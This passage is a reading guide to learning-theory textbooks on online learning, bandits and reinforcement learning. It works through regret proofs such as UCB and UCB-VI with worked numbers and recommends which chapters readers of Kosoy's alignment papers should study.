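The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It equals the depth of the deepest tree in which each node is an input, each of its two branches is a label, and every path from the root to a leaf agrees with some hypothesis in the class. The adversary walks down the tree and always reveals the label that the learner didn't predict. The book's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* never makes more mistakes than this depth. It works like Halving, but compares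 the two groups of hypotheses by Littlestone dimension instead of by size.

If the 1,000 rules are thresholds, the adversary can force all 9 mistakes by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time, as in a binary search. If every real number is a possible threshold, the adversary can continue this search and force mistakes forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The VC dimension is still 1, so a learner needs only 37 random examples. Finite Littlestone dimension is therefore a considerably stronger assumption than finite VC dimension.

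When no rule is perfect, the chapter measures regret against the best rule in hindsight. A deterministic learner can't keep this regret low even with two rules, "always tasty" and "never tasty", because the adversary can make every prediction wrong while one of the rules is right at least half the time. To get low regret, the learner has to randomize its predictions, and the adversary has to fix the true label before seeing the prediction.

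The *Weighted-Majority* algorithm gives every rule a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by e^(−η) each time the rule is wrong. In each round it follows one rule, drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Let L be the learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds and L* the best rule's number. The total weight starts at 1,000 and ends at no more than 1,000 · e^(−ηL + η²T/2). It is also at least the weight of the best rule, e^(−ηL*). Taking logarithms gives

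L − L* ≤ ln(1,000)/η + ηT/2.

The first term falls as η grows and the second rises. The best choice is η = √(2 ln(1,000)/T), which keeps the regret to at most √(2 ln(1,000) · T), or about 3.7√T. That is at most 118 extra mistakes in 1,000 rounds, and the bound on average regret per round falls to 0.1 at 1,382 rounds. For an infinite class, the Littlestone dimension times ln(eT) can replace ln(1,000).

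This proof is worth learning by heart. It follows Halving's argument but uses weights instead of a count of surviving rules, and it reappears in bandit theory, where Exp3 applies the same update to estimated rewards.

### Which chapters to read first

The table ranks the chapters by how soon a reader needs them.

| Part of the book | Content | Goal | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters 2 and 3 | Finite classes, PAC learning | Following | In full |
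| §21.1 | Halving, Littlestone dimension | Following | In full |
| §§6.1–6.4 | VC dimension | Following | Definitions, examples and the main theorem |
| §§8.1–8.2 | Computing time | Following papers on computational hardness | Quickly, without the formal definition |
| Chapter 4 and Appendix B | Uniform convergence, concentration inequalities | Checking | In full, with exercises |
| §21.2 | Weighted-Majority | Checking | In full |
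| Chapter 5 and §6.5 | No-free-lunch theorem, Sauer's lemma | Extending | In full |
| Chapter 7 | Preferences among hypotheses | Extending | Skim, except §7.3 |

Section 7.3 is an exception because it gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its description. Related ideas appear in the later parts of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Chapter 8 explains why such weights don't make learning practical. At ε = 0.1, about 100,000 examples are enough to learn the class of all C++ programs of at most 1,000 bits, but trying every program would take around 2^1000 steps.

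Sections 21.3 and 21.4, on online convex optimization and the Perceptron, can wait. They rely on four chapters of Part II.

### No exploration

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say they focus mainly on learning from a batch of labelled data "with a passive learner". Even in chapter 21, the learner finds out the right answer whatever it predicts, so neither setting gives it a reason to explore.

Suppose we change the papaya problem so that the learner tastes only the papayas it predicts are tasty. If Halving's vote wrongly rejects a papaya, the learner never finds out, so it discards no rules and will reject the same kind of papaya next time. The bound of 9 mistakes no longer holds, and the number of mistakes can grow forever. To avoid this, the learner must sometimes taste a papaya it expects to be bad. The book doesn't cover how often to do this, so the reader needs bandit theory for that.

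Kosoy's list pairs the book with Kearns and Vazirani's *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*, especially chapter 8, which covers learning finite automata by experiment. In that setting, the learner does choose what to test.

### A shorter route

Section 2 of Foster and Rakhlin's monograph covers similar material in 19 pages. It proves the same bound of 2,120 examples in a few lines, and also that following the rule with the fewest past mistakes can fail against an adversary. But it treats only finite classes, so it doesn't teach the VC dimension.

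In return, it has material that better prepares readers for its later chapters. One result concerns probabilistic forecasts, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If a learner averages 1,000 forecasting models using Bayes' rule, its total loss exceeds that of the best model by at most ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, however long the sequence and even if no model is correct. If one of the models is correct, the same number also bounds the learner's total error in estimating the true probabilities, even when the learner's actions determine which cases come up. Foster and Rakhlin use bounds of this kind to turn estimation methods into methods for choosing actions.

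The short route suits readers who have already taken a course in statistical learning theory and mainly want to read about bandits or decision-making. It's a poor choice for anyone who wants to read *Ambiguous Online Learning* or the paper on asking a mentor for help, because both depend on the Littlestone dimension. Beginners can read it too, but it leaves out many constants, which makes numbers like those above harder to derive.

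### The detour through Part II

Reading straight on from chapter 8 is an easy way to waste time on this book. Part II spends about 170 pages on linear predictors, boosting, support vector machines, decision trees, neural networks and other methods. This material suits a machine-learning course, and the book's 14-week introductory plan devotes at least half its weeks to it. The plan leaves out chapters 8 and 21, so someone who follows it won't encounter Halving or the Littlestone dimension.

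A reader can notice the mistake from the exercises. If for several weeks they have all been about fitting a predictor to a fixed dataset, with no adversary and no count of mistakes over time, it's time to skip to chapter 21. A more direct check is to derive 100, 2,120 and 9 without the book. Someone who can do this and explain which assumption changed each time doesn't need Part II before starting on bandits.

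## Bandits: Lattimore and Szepesvári

A learner that pulls only the arm it expects to be best can stay wrong about the others forever. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the better average. A quarter of the time, the second arm gives 0 on its first trial, and the learner never goes back to it. It then loses an average of 0.25 per round, so its regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 625 on average. Bandit theory studies how much exploration is needed to avoid this, and *Bandit Algorithms* covers it most fully of the four texts.

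The book has 38 chapters in eight parts, and 483 pages before the bibliography. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* recommends Parts II, III, V and VIII, which add up to 17 chapters and 217 pages.

| Part | Chapters | Pages | Content | On Kosoy's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1–5 | 72 | Definitions, probability, concentration inequalities | No |
| II | 6–10 | 50 | Finitely many arms with fixed reward distributions | Yes |
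| III | 11–12 | 30 | Finitely many arms with adversarial rewards | Yes |
| IV | 13–17 | 38 | Lower bounds | No |
| V | 18–25 | 74 | Contextual and linear bandits | Yes |
| VI | 26–29 | 48 | Convex analysis, adversarial linear bandits | No |
| VII | 30–36 | 108 | Ranking, changing environments, Bayesian methods and other topics | No |
| VIII | 37–38 | 63 | Partial monitoring, Markov decision processes | Yes |

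Part II is hard to read without some of Part I. Kosoy's list also recommends Durrett's probability textbook, which covers the material in chapters 2 and 3 of Part I. Durrett's book doesn't replace chapters 4 and 5, which define regret and prove the inequalities that later proofs rely on.

Page counts here are for the printed book. The free edition has the same chapters but different page numbers. An older free draft from July 2018 has 37 chapters, and partial monitoring is chapter 36 there instead of 37. Chapters 1 to 33 kept their numbers.

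Lattimore and Szepesvári mark six chapters (2, 3, 9, 10, 14 and 26) with a kangaroo to show that some readers can skip them. Some of these chapters contain background that an expert already knows, and others contain detail that a first-time reader doesn't need. Chapters 9 and 10 are detail that almost everyone can skip at first. Chapter 14 is background on information theory, and a beginner who skips it will struggle with the lower bounds.

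### The Upper Confidence Bound proof

Chapter 6 begins with *explore-then-commit*, a simple remedy for greedy play. The learner pulls every arm m times, then pulls whichever did best in every remaining round. With two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.5, normally distributed noise of variance 1, and 10,000 rounds, always choosing the worse arm gives a regret of 5,000. If the learner knows the gap, it should pull each arm about 104 times, and Lattimore and Szepesvári's bound on its regret is then 60.

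But a learner rarely knows the gap. If the gap were actually 0.1, 104 pulls of each arm would leave a 24% chance of committing to the worse arm for the remaining 9,792 rounds. Choosing m from the number of rounds alone gives regret of order n^(2/3), the same rate as the slow version of Kosoy and Pathak's learner.

The *Upper Confidence Bound* (UCB) algorithm in chapter 7 doesn't need to know the gap. In each round it computes an *index* for every arm,

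average reward so far + √(2 ln(1/δ) / number of pulls so far),

and pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. The number δ is a small probability that the proof will choose.

The proof takes one inequality from chapter 5 as given. If you average s independent rewards from an arm, the chance that the average falls below the arm's true mean by at least √(2 ln(1/δ)/s) is at most δ, and the same bound holds for exceeding the mean by that much. This is Hoeffding's inequality adapted to noise the book calls 1-subgaussian, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1.

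The first step is to split the regret by arm. Each pull of an arm adds its gap to the regret, where the gap is the amount by which the arm's mean falls short of the best arm's. The regret is therefore the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the expected number of pulls. In the example it is 0.5 times the expected number of pulls of the worse arm.

The second step is to bound the number of those pulls. Suppose that the better arm's index never falls below that arm's true mean, and that the worse arm's index is below the same mean once the worse arm has had 590 pulls. Then the algorithm never pulls the worse arm a 591st time, because the better arm has the higher index from then on. The remaining step is to show that both suppositions are very likely to hold.

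With δ = 1/n², or one in 100 million, the worse arm's bonus after 590 pulls is just under 0.25, half the gap. Its index can then reach the better arm's mean only if its observed average exceeds its true mean by at least 0.25. The chance of that is also about one in 100 million.

The better arm needs more care because the number of times the learner has pulled it depends on the rewards it gave, while the inequality assumes a fixed number of samples. Exercise 7.1 asks readers to show that someone who can choose when to stop sampling can wait until the average is far enough off to violate the bound, which happens with probability one. Lattimore and Szepesvári avoid this problem by imagining that a list of rewards for each arm is drawn before the game starts and that each pull reveals the next entry. They then apply the inequality to the average of the first n entries, for each n up to 10,000.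 By the union bound, the chance that any of these averages is too low by more than its bonus is at most 10,000 times one in 100 million, or one in 10,000.

If something does go wrong, the worse arm might get all 10,000 pulls. Since this happens at most about once in 10,000 games, it adds only one pull on average. The expected number of pulls is therefore at most about 591, and the regret at most 295.5. The book's theorem rounds up slightly:

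Rₙ ≤ Σ (3Δᵢ + 16 ln(n)/Δᵢ),

where the sum runs over the arms with a positive gap Δᵢ. In the example this is 1.5 + 294.7, or about 296.

The choice of δ is a compromise. With δ = 1/n, the n failure probabilities would add up to 1, which is a useless bound on a probability. Failures would be even rarer with δ = 1/n⁴, but the 590 pulls would double, because that number is proportional to ln(1/δ).

The bound is loose. If every average were exactly right, the two indices would be equal once the worse arm had received about 117 of the 10,000 pulls, for a regret of about 59. The proof is more useful for showing how slowly regret grows. Doubling the number of rounds adds only 22 to the bound, compared with 5,000 to the regret of always pulling the worse arm.

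The formula is useless for very small gaps. With a gap of 0.01 it gives more than 14,000, although a learner that always chose the wrong arm would have a regret of only 100. Regret can never exceed n times the gap, so the smaller of the two limits bounds it for every gap. As the gap grows, n times the gap rises and the formula falls, and they meet at a gap of about 0.12, where both are about 1,214. UCB's regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most about 1,214 for any two arms. The gap at which the limits meet is proportional to √(ln(n)/n), so this worst-case bound grows like √(n ln n). For k arms, the book proves a bound of 8√(nk ln n) plus three times the sum of the gaps.

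Kosoy's thesis quotes both theorems and then describes an algorithm worth studying next. In a repeated zero-sum game with unknown payoffs, *Game UCB* keeps an upper confidence bound on the payoff of every pair of moves and plays the maximin strategy for the resulting optimistic table. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of moves the opponent has, a factor that adversarial bandit algorithms can avoid. Against an opponent with 100 moves, its guarantee is therefore about ten times worse. Kosoy also proves that optimism can do much better in games with a clear enough gap, where the regret of her IUCB algorithm grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

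### Linear bandits

The UCB bound grows with the number of arms, so it gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many. In one of the book's exercises, readers simulate 5,000 rounds with up to 1,000 arms. With 1,000 arms, the UCB bound is about 52,000, although the loss cannot exceed 10,000.

Chapter 19 solves the problem by assuming that the arms are related. In a *stochastic linear bandit*, each arm is a list of d numbers, called features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights θ. With two features, a learner that pulls (1, 0) and (0, 1) often enough can estimate the average reward of (1, 1) and every other arm.

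The algorithm, LinUCB, estimates θ by least squares and builds an ellipsoid around the estimate that very probably contains the true θ. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions the learner has tried more often. LinUCB computes the highest average reward each arm could have under any θ in the ellipsoid, then pulls the arm with the largest value.

The proof bounds the regret in each round by the ellipsoid's width in the direction of the chosen arm, times a factor that grows slowly with n. Counting the pulls of each bad arm wouldn't work, because there may be infinitely many of them. The widths can't stay large, because choosing an arm in a direction of width w multiplies the determinant of a certain matrix by 1 + w². Bounded features limit how large the determinant can get, which limits the sum of the squared widths. With two features, arms of length at most 1 and the simplest choice of starting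 matrix, the squared widths over 10,000 rounds add up to at most 34, so the average width is at most 0.06. The resulting regret is about d√n times a logarithm, however many arms there are.

One reason linear bandits matter for robust models is that they already are robust models. In Kosoy's version, the average reward of each arm is fixed, but the rest of the distribution may change arbitrarily from round to round. Each arm therefore has a credal set containing every distribution with that average. The arm's guaranteed average reward then equals its actual average reward, so the robust and ordinary definitions of regret agree. In general robust models, the conditions on the distributions may not determine the average reward.

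The second reason is the argument that bounds how often Kosoy and Pathak's learner can enlarge its ellipsoid. In exercise 19.3, the reader proves a similar bound on the number of rounds in which the width exceeds 1. For two features and the same starting matrix, the bound is seven rounds. Kosoy and Pathak's learner and IUCB both pull an arm many times before choosing again. Exercises 7.4, 7.5 and 19.4 are good practice for this because they involve proving regret bounds for algorithms that only occasionally update their choice.

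Chapter 20 proves that the ellipsoid contains θ with high probability. This is harder than in the two-arm case because the learner chooses each arm based on earlier rewards. Readers who only want to follow a paper can accept the result and skip the chapter.

### Partial monitoring

Chapter 37 of *Bandit Algorithms* covers partial monitoring, where the learner's feedback is separate from its reward. None of the other three texts treats the topic at length.

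The book's main example is a spam filter. For each email, the filter can guess "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or it can ask a person, with a loss of c. Only asking reveals the right answer. An optimistic learner fails badly here because, if it assumes its guess is right, it never asks and so never sees evidence that it is wrong.

Suppose c is greater than 0.5, so that asking has a higher expected loss than guessing at random. An adversary can make each email spam with probability either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. The learner needs about 1/ε² questions to find out which, and each question adds at least c − 0.5 to its regret. If it doesn't find out, its regret is about nε. With ε = n^(−1/3), both amounts are of order n^(2/3), so no algorithm can do better than that. Over a million emails, n^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √n. If c is 0.5 or less, regret of order √n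 is possible, because the learner can ask questions without doing much worse than the best guess.

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every finite game of this kind has a worst-case regret of 0 or of order √n, n^(2/3) or n. If the learner can compare any two rival best actions by playing only actions that are as good as those two when they tie, the rate is √n. If the comparison requires playing clearly worse actions, the rate is n^(2/3). If no actions allow the comparison, regret grows in proportion to n. Kosoy's theorem on the number of mistakes in ambiguous online learning is of the same type.

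In a robust bandit, too, an adversary picks the outcome, and the reward is a known function of the arm and the outcome. But the adversary is constrained by a credal set the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees the full outcome. Kosoy stresses that feedback beyond the reward is important. In her traffic example, a city that saw only the total waiting time would struggle to work out how much came from each road, so it couldn't easily test a hypothesis about the number of trips.

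No paper discussed so far depends on the theory of partial monitoring, so it isn't urgent. It is useful for extending the robust theory, for example to problems where the learner doesn't see the whole outcome. Optimism may then fail, as it does for the spam filter. The first three sections of the chapter, about eight pages, cover the examples and the classification, and the rest is proofs.

### What Kosoy's selection leaves out

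The parts missing from the reading list matter for some of the papers, mainly for readers who want to check or extend them.

The most serious omission is Part IV, on lower bounds. The basic idea is to find two environments that look almost alike but have different best arms. After 10,000 pulls, an arm's average reward is still uncertain by about 0.01, so a learner can't reliably tell whether the arm is 0.01 better or 0.01 worse than a known alternative. Whatever the learner does, in one of the two cases it will often choose the wrong arm and lose some fixed fraction of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, which is √n for n = 10,000 rounds.

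Chapters 13 to 15 turn this idea into proofs in 22 pages. Readers can follow every paper in the robust-bandit group without these chapters, but they need them to extend any of the papers or to check the lower bounds in Kosoy's thesis, which take up about 20 pages of appendices. Chapter 24, which is on Kosoy's list, also uses the tools from Chapters 13 to 15. It contains the lower bound for linear bandits whose arms fill a ball, which is essentially the one that applies to Kosoy and Pathak's learner.

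Chapter 26, on convex analysis, helps with checking the proofs in Kosoy's thesis and in Kosoy and Pathak's paper. It covers convex sets and projections, but much of its 11 pages prepares readers for the adversarial algorithms in the next two chapters. Reading it alone won't make either set of proofs easy. The thesis, for instance, needs estimates of the angles between a subspace and the boundary of a convex set.

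The thesis also quotes one theorem from chapter 27, on adversarial linear bandits. Kosoy uses it only as background, so the statement is enough.

The Bayesian chapters, 34 to 36, take up 52 pages. Readers of Ahamed and colleagues' paper need only about eight of them: the first two sections of chapter 34, on Bayesian updating, and the first section of chapter 36, on Thompson sampling. Exercise 36.16 is particularly relevant because readers produce a harmless version of the failure in the paper's experiment. They run Thompson sampling with a prior that is wrong about the arms and plot how the regret changes with the strength of the prior.

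### A reading order

The table puts chapters needed to follow a paper first. Together these come to 79 pages, or 87 with the Bayesian sections.

| Chapters | Pages | Reason to read | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 28 | Regret, its split by arm, the concentration inequality | Following |
| 6 | 9 | The first complete regret proof, for a method that has to know the gap | Following |
| 7 | 13 | Optimism, and the model for later proofs | Following; the proof is for checking |
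| 11 | 15 | Regret when the rewards follow no fixed distribution | Following |
| 19 | 14 | Infinitely many arms, confidence ellipsoids | Following |
| §§34.1, 34.2 and 36.1 | 8 | Priors and Thompson sampling, for Ahamed and colleagues' paper | Following |
| 20 | 12 | Why the ellipsoid contains the true weights | Checking |
| 26 | 11 | Convex sets, projections | Checking |
| 13–15 | 22 | Lower bounds | Extending; checking Kosoy's lower bounds |
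| 24 | 8 | Lower bounds for linear bandits | Extending |
| §§37.1–37.3 | 8 | What happens when feedback and reward come apart | Extending |

Section 4.6 is worth reading alongside the UCB proof, even though the book marks it as skippable, because it describes the device of drawing the rewards in advance.

Chapter 11 shows how Exp3 estimates the rewards that the Weighted-Majority update needs. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so Exp3 divides that reward by the probability of choosing the arm. If it chooses an arm with probability 0.1 and the arm gives a reward of 0.6, the estimate is 6 in the rounds when it chooses that arm and 0 in the others, which averages to 0.6. The proof mostly follows the one for Weighted-Majority, but it also has to control the noise in these estimates.

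Chapters 8, 9, 10 and 12 can wait. Chapter 8 removes the need to know the number of rounds in advance and improves the constants. Chapter 9 removes the logarithm from the worst-case bound, and reading the thesis requires only the statement of its main theorem. Chapter 10 sharpens the bounds for rewards of 0 or 1. Chapter 12 proves versions of Exp3's guarantee that hold with high probability instead of on average.

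In Part V, chapter 18 covers contextual bandits and is more useful when read just before Foster and Rakhlin's later sections. Chapters 21 to 23 cover special cases of linear bandits. Chapter 25 is worth reading for its example of optimism doing poorly. In a linear bandit, pulling a low-reward arm can reveal a lot about the other arms, and an optimistic learner may avoid it even when a few pulls would increase its total reward.

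Chapter 31 covers environments that change over time, but its approach differs from that of robust models. It compares the learner with a sequence of arms that switches only a few times, and doesn't use a guaranteed reward. Chapter 38 covers Markov decision processes, which Agarwal and colleagues treat at much greater length. Lattimore has also published *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2026), on a specialised topic that none of these papers requires.

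### Shorter routes

For most readers, the shortest adequate route is chapter 6 of Agarwal and colleagues' draft, which proves regret bounds for UCB and LinUCB and is enough preparation for Kosoy and Pathak's main text. It leaves out adversarial bandits and partial monitoring, and it offers little practice. The chapter mainly prepares readers for exploration in Markov decision processes, so people who plan to read the rest of the draft lose nothing by starting there.

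Section 3 of Foster and Rakhlin's monograph takes 19 pages. It explains why greedy learners fail and covers UCB, with short optional parts on Thompson sampling and Exp3. In their UCB proof, Foster and Rakhlin bound each round's regret by the width of the chosen arm's confidence interval and add up the widths, whereas the proof in chapter 7 counts the pulls of each bad arm. The LinUCB proof also adds up widths, so theirs is the better version to learn for linear bandits. Their bounds hide the constants, though, so a reader couldn't get a figure like 296 from them. Linear bandits don't come until the next section, and partial monitoring appears only in passing examples.

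Slivkins (2019) wrote the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* and was still revising the free version in 2024. It covers two topics missing from Kosoy's selection, lower bounds in chapter 2 and Thompson sampling in chapter 3. An appendix gives background on concentration inequalities and relative entropy, and a chapter on bandits and zero-sum games helps with understanding maximin values. But the book covers linear contextual bandits only briefly and omits the proofs, so readers checking Kosoy and Pathak's work will still need chapters 19 and 20 of *Bandit Algorithms*.

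Kosoy's own alternative is sections 1, 2 and 5 of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's 2012 survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. The survey is concise, and its section on stochastic bandits covers much of the same material as chapter 7 of *Bandit Algorithms*. Lattimore and Szepesvári credit it with the worst-case version of the UCB bound. Section 5 treats linear bandits mainly in the adversarial setting, where the algorithms don't use confidence ellipsoids. The survey therefore complements the book well but is a poor substitute for chapter 19, the chapter the robust-bandit papers draw on most.

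## Reinforcement learning: Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun

In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only that round's reward. In a Markov decision process, it can also put the learner in a worse position, and the learner may need many good choices in a row before it sees any reward. For example, suppose a corridor has ten rooms, each with four doors. In each of the first nine rooms, one door leads to the next room and the other three lead back to the first. In the tenth room, one door gives a reward of 1, and all four lead back to the first room. A learner that starts in the first room and picks ten doors at random gets the reward with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Treating every sequence of ten doors as an arm doesn't help, because there are over a million arms.

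Agarwal and colleagues use a similar chain of states to show why agents need to explore deliberately. Their monograph is the standard reference on how to do this, but they never finished it. The current version is the working draft of 31 January 2022. An October 2019 draft, written by three authors before Wen Sun joined, contained the note "not yet at the level of publication". Parts of the 2022 text are still lecture notes. Chapter 8 refers to something "we saw in the Generalization Lecture", and a section on Q-learning consists of the words "to be added". Chapters 10 and 17 are about two pages each. Chapter 17 covers partially observable MDPs, where the agent can't see the state directly, so readers who need that topic have to look elsewhere.

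### Chapters 1 and 2

Chapter 1 defines value functions and the Q-value, which is the value of a state when the agent's next action is fixed. It then proves that a single policy, which depends only on the current state, is best from every starting state, even compared with policies that randomize or remember the whole history. The rest of the theory can therefore search among simple policies without missing a better one.

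With a fixed number of steps, the best policy can also depend on how many steps remain. Readers should include the short sections on this finite-horizon setting (1.2 and 1.3.3), because chapter 7 relies on them. The section on the performance difference lemma is also worth reading, though the draft labels it a bonus.

In chapter 2, the learner has a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner therefore doesn't need to explore, and the only question is how many samples it needs to plan well. The corridor's transition table has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries, but the learner can find a good policy without estimating each one accurately. It only needs to predict the average value of the next state, which is a single number for each state and action. The same idea improves the regret bound in chapter 7.

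### Optimistic value iteration

Chapter 7 covers episodic learning. The environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the agent plays K episodes. In the corridor, S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn where the doors lead. The algorithm, *UCB-VI* (upper confidence bound value iteration), performs the same four steps in every episode.

1. **Estimate the transitions.** For each room, door and step of the episode, the agent calculates how often that door has led to each room. It keeps a separate table for each step, so the corridor needs 400 counters of the form N(step, room, door).
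2. **Add a bonus.** The agent adds 2H√(L/N) to the reward of every door, where N is the counter and L = ln(SAHK/δ). As in the UCB proof, δ is a small failure probability. The proof sets it to 1/(KH).
3. **Plan backwards.** Starting from the last step, the agent calculates each door's value as its reward, plus its bonus, plus the estimated average value of the room it leads to. It caps the result at H, since no episode can pay more than that. A room's value is that of its best door.
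4. **Act.** The agent plays one episode with the door of highest value in every room, then updates the counters.

Backward planning makes the agent travel in order to explore. Suppose it has never tried one of the doors in room 5. That door gets the maximum value of 10, so room 5 does too. This raises the value of the door in room 4 that leads there, then of the one in room 3, and so on back to the start, so the agent walks to room 5 to try the door. For a million episodes, L is about 36, and the bonus alone exceeds the cap until the agent has tried a door 144 times at a given step.

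The proof has the same structure as the one for UCB. It first shows that the planned value V̂ is at least the true optimal value V*. This holds after the last step, when both are zero. If it holds at step h + 1, then at step h the planned value of a door exceeds its true value by at least

bonus + (P̂ − P) · V*,

where P̂ and P are the estimated and true probabilities of the next room, and the dot means averaging V* over those rooms. V* doesn't depend on the data, so a concentration inequality limits the second term to 2H√(L/N), which is exactly the bonus. The difference can't be negative, and the argument moves back one step.

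The agent's regret in an episode is therefore at most V̂ − V^π, where V^π is what its policy π really earns. The draft leaves the next inequality as an exercise and says that the authors prove it "in the lecture". It takes only two lines. For the door the policy chooses, V̂ is at most reward + bonus + P̂ · V̂′ and V^π equals reward + P · V^π′, where the dash marks values one step later. Subtracting gives

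V̂ − V^π ≤ bonus + (P̂ − P) · V̂′ + P · (V̂′ − V^π′).

The last term is the same gap one step later, averaged over the rooms the agent reaches. Repeating the subtraction until the end of the episode leaves a sum of bonuses and estimation errors along the agent's path. The errors now involve V̂, which depends on the data, so the proof has to bound them for every possible value function at once. This raises the bound by a factor of about √S, and each step adds at most 10H√(SL/N) to the gap.

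The remaining step is to add up 1/√N over all visits. A counter that reaches n contributes at most 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. The sum of these bounds is largest when the visits are spread evenly, where it equals 2H√(SAK).

### The bound in numbers

Multiplying the two factors gives a regret of at most

20 · H²S · √(AK · ln(SAH²K²)).

Agarwal and colleagues print 10 instead of 20. Their lemma on the sum of 1/√N contains the factor of 2, but they drop it when they use the lemma in the final step. They also skip each counter's first visit, when N is 0 and the bonus is undefined. Counting the maximum loss for all of those episodes adds at most H²SA, or 4,000 in the corridor. Neither slip affects the rate, but a reader who wants to check papers should be able to find errors like these.

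After a million episodes in the corridor, the regret bound is about 240 million, although an agent that never found the reward would have a regret of only one million. The guaranteed loss per episode falls below 1 after about 94 billion episodes, by which time a random agent would have found the reward tens of thousands of times. The guarantee compares better with random exploration in longer corridors: with 50 rooms and 50 moves, a random agent needs about 10³⁰ episodes to find the reward once, while the bound becomes informative after about 2 × 10¹⁵. Both numbers are too large to be useful in practice, but the first grows exponentially with the length of the corridor and the second roughly as its sixth power.

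A refined analysis in the same chapter reduces the dependence on S. It splits V̂ into V*, which needs no √S, and the difference V̂ − V*, which shrinks as the agent learns. The regret is then at most

8e · H²√(SAK · ln(SAH²K²)) + 2e · H³S²A · ln(K) · ln(SAH²K²).

For the ten-room corridor, the refined bound falls below 1 per episode after about 16 billion episodes, compared with 94 billion for the simple bound. Its second term grows only logarithmically with K but starts large, so the refined bound is worse than the simple one in short runs. Its dependence on H is not the best possible, and Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun say that improving it requires a different bonus, based on the variance of the next state's value.

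A regret bound also implies learnability, because it can be used to find a single good policy. In 2026 slides on UCB-VI for a University of Washington course, Jamieson picks one of the K policies at random. With probability at least one half, its expected loss is at most twice the bound on average regret. Repeating the whole procedure five times reduces the chance that every run fails to below 5%, and one then keeps the policy that tests best.

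### Learning without resets

Lattimore and Szepesvári remove the resets in chapter 38 of *Bandit Algorithms*, "Markov Decision Processes". The agent makes n moves in one unbroken run, and the benchmark for its total reward is n times the highest long-run average reward of any policy. In the corridor, the best policy earns 1 every ten moves, so the benchmark is 0.1n.

Without resets, it matters how quickly the agent can recover from a mistake. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the *diameter* D, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. The corridor's diameter is 9, because the agent must choose the correct door nine times to get from the first room to the tenth.

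Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of transition tables that are compatible with the data. It finds the table in the set that allows the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it until the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled, then plans again. Replanning after every step can produce linear regret, because the agent may keep switching plans halfway to a goal. Exercise 38.19 in Lattimore and Szepesvári covers such a case.

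Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's regret is at most D·S·√(An). Chapter 7's bound for K episodes of H steps is H²S√(AK), which equals H^1.5 · S√(An) when written in terms of the total number of steps, n = HK. The extra √H comes from estimating the transition probabilities separately for each step of the episode. If those probabilities are the same at every step, the agent can pool its data, and the sum of bonuses then gives H·S·√(An), which is UCRL2's bound with the episode length H in place of the diameter D.

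Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(DSAn) on every MDP with diameter D. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of √(DS), or about 9.5 in the corridor. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) closes this gap up to logarithms, using confidence bounds that depend on the variance.

Suppose that one of the wrong doors in room 4 leads to a cell with no exit. In chapter 7 this changes little, because the agent is back in the first room after ten moves and has just one more state to learn about. In chapter 38 the diameter becomes infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. The cell is one of Kosoy's traps, and Lattimore and Szepesvári call competing with a fully informed agent "hopeless" when a trap exists. Chapter 38 states the difficulty precisely but then considers only MDPs without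 traps, so it offers no solution.

### Which treatment a paper assumes

Foster and Rakhlin cover the episodic case in section 6 of their monograph. They also present UCB-VI, but devote a subsection to the tools for comparing values under two models, including the step that the January 2022 draft leaves out. Their second algorithm is based on Estimation-to-Decisions, their method for turning estimates into actions, and prepares readers for their general theory.

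| | Agarwal and colleagues, chapter 7 | Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapter 38 | Foster and Rakhlin, section 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 pages | 32 pages | 24 pages |
| Resets | After every H steps | Never | After every H steps |
| Benchmark | Best policy's expected reward in each episode | Best long-run average reward, times n | Best policy's expected reward in each episode |
| "Horizon" | H, the length of an episode | n, the total number of steps | H, the length of an episode |
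| Algorithm | UCB-VI | UCRL2 | UCB-VI, then Estimation-to-Decisions |
| Regret, without constants and logarithms | H²S√(AK), or H²√(SAK) for large K | DS√(An) | Grows like √K for UCB-VI |

The alignment paper that uses this material most directly is Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). In its episodic setting, a policy for a whole episode counts as one action, and the resulting trajectory is its outcome. Nature may choose each transition from a set of distributions, as when a robot learns to clean a house where objects behave predictably and people don't. Regret is measured against the maximin value, as in robust bandits. Appel and Kosoy have good reason not to use the best policy in hindsight as the benchmark, since earlier work found robust MDPs where regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

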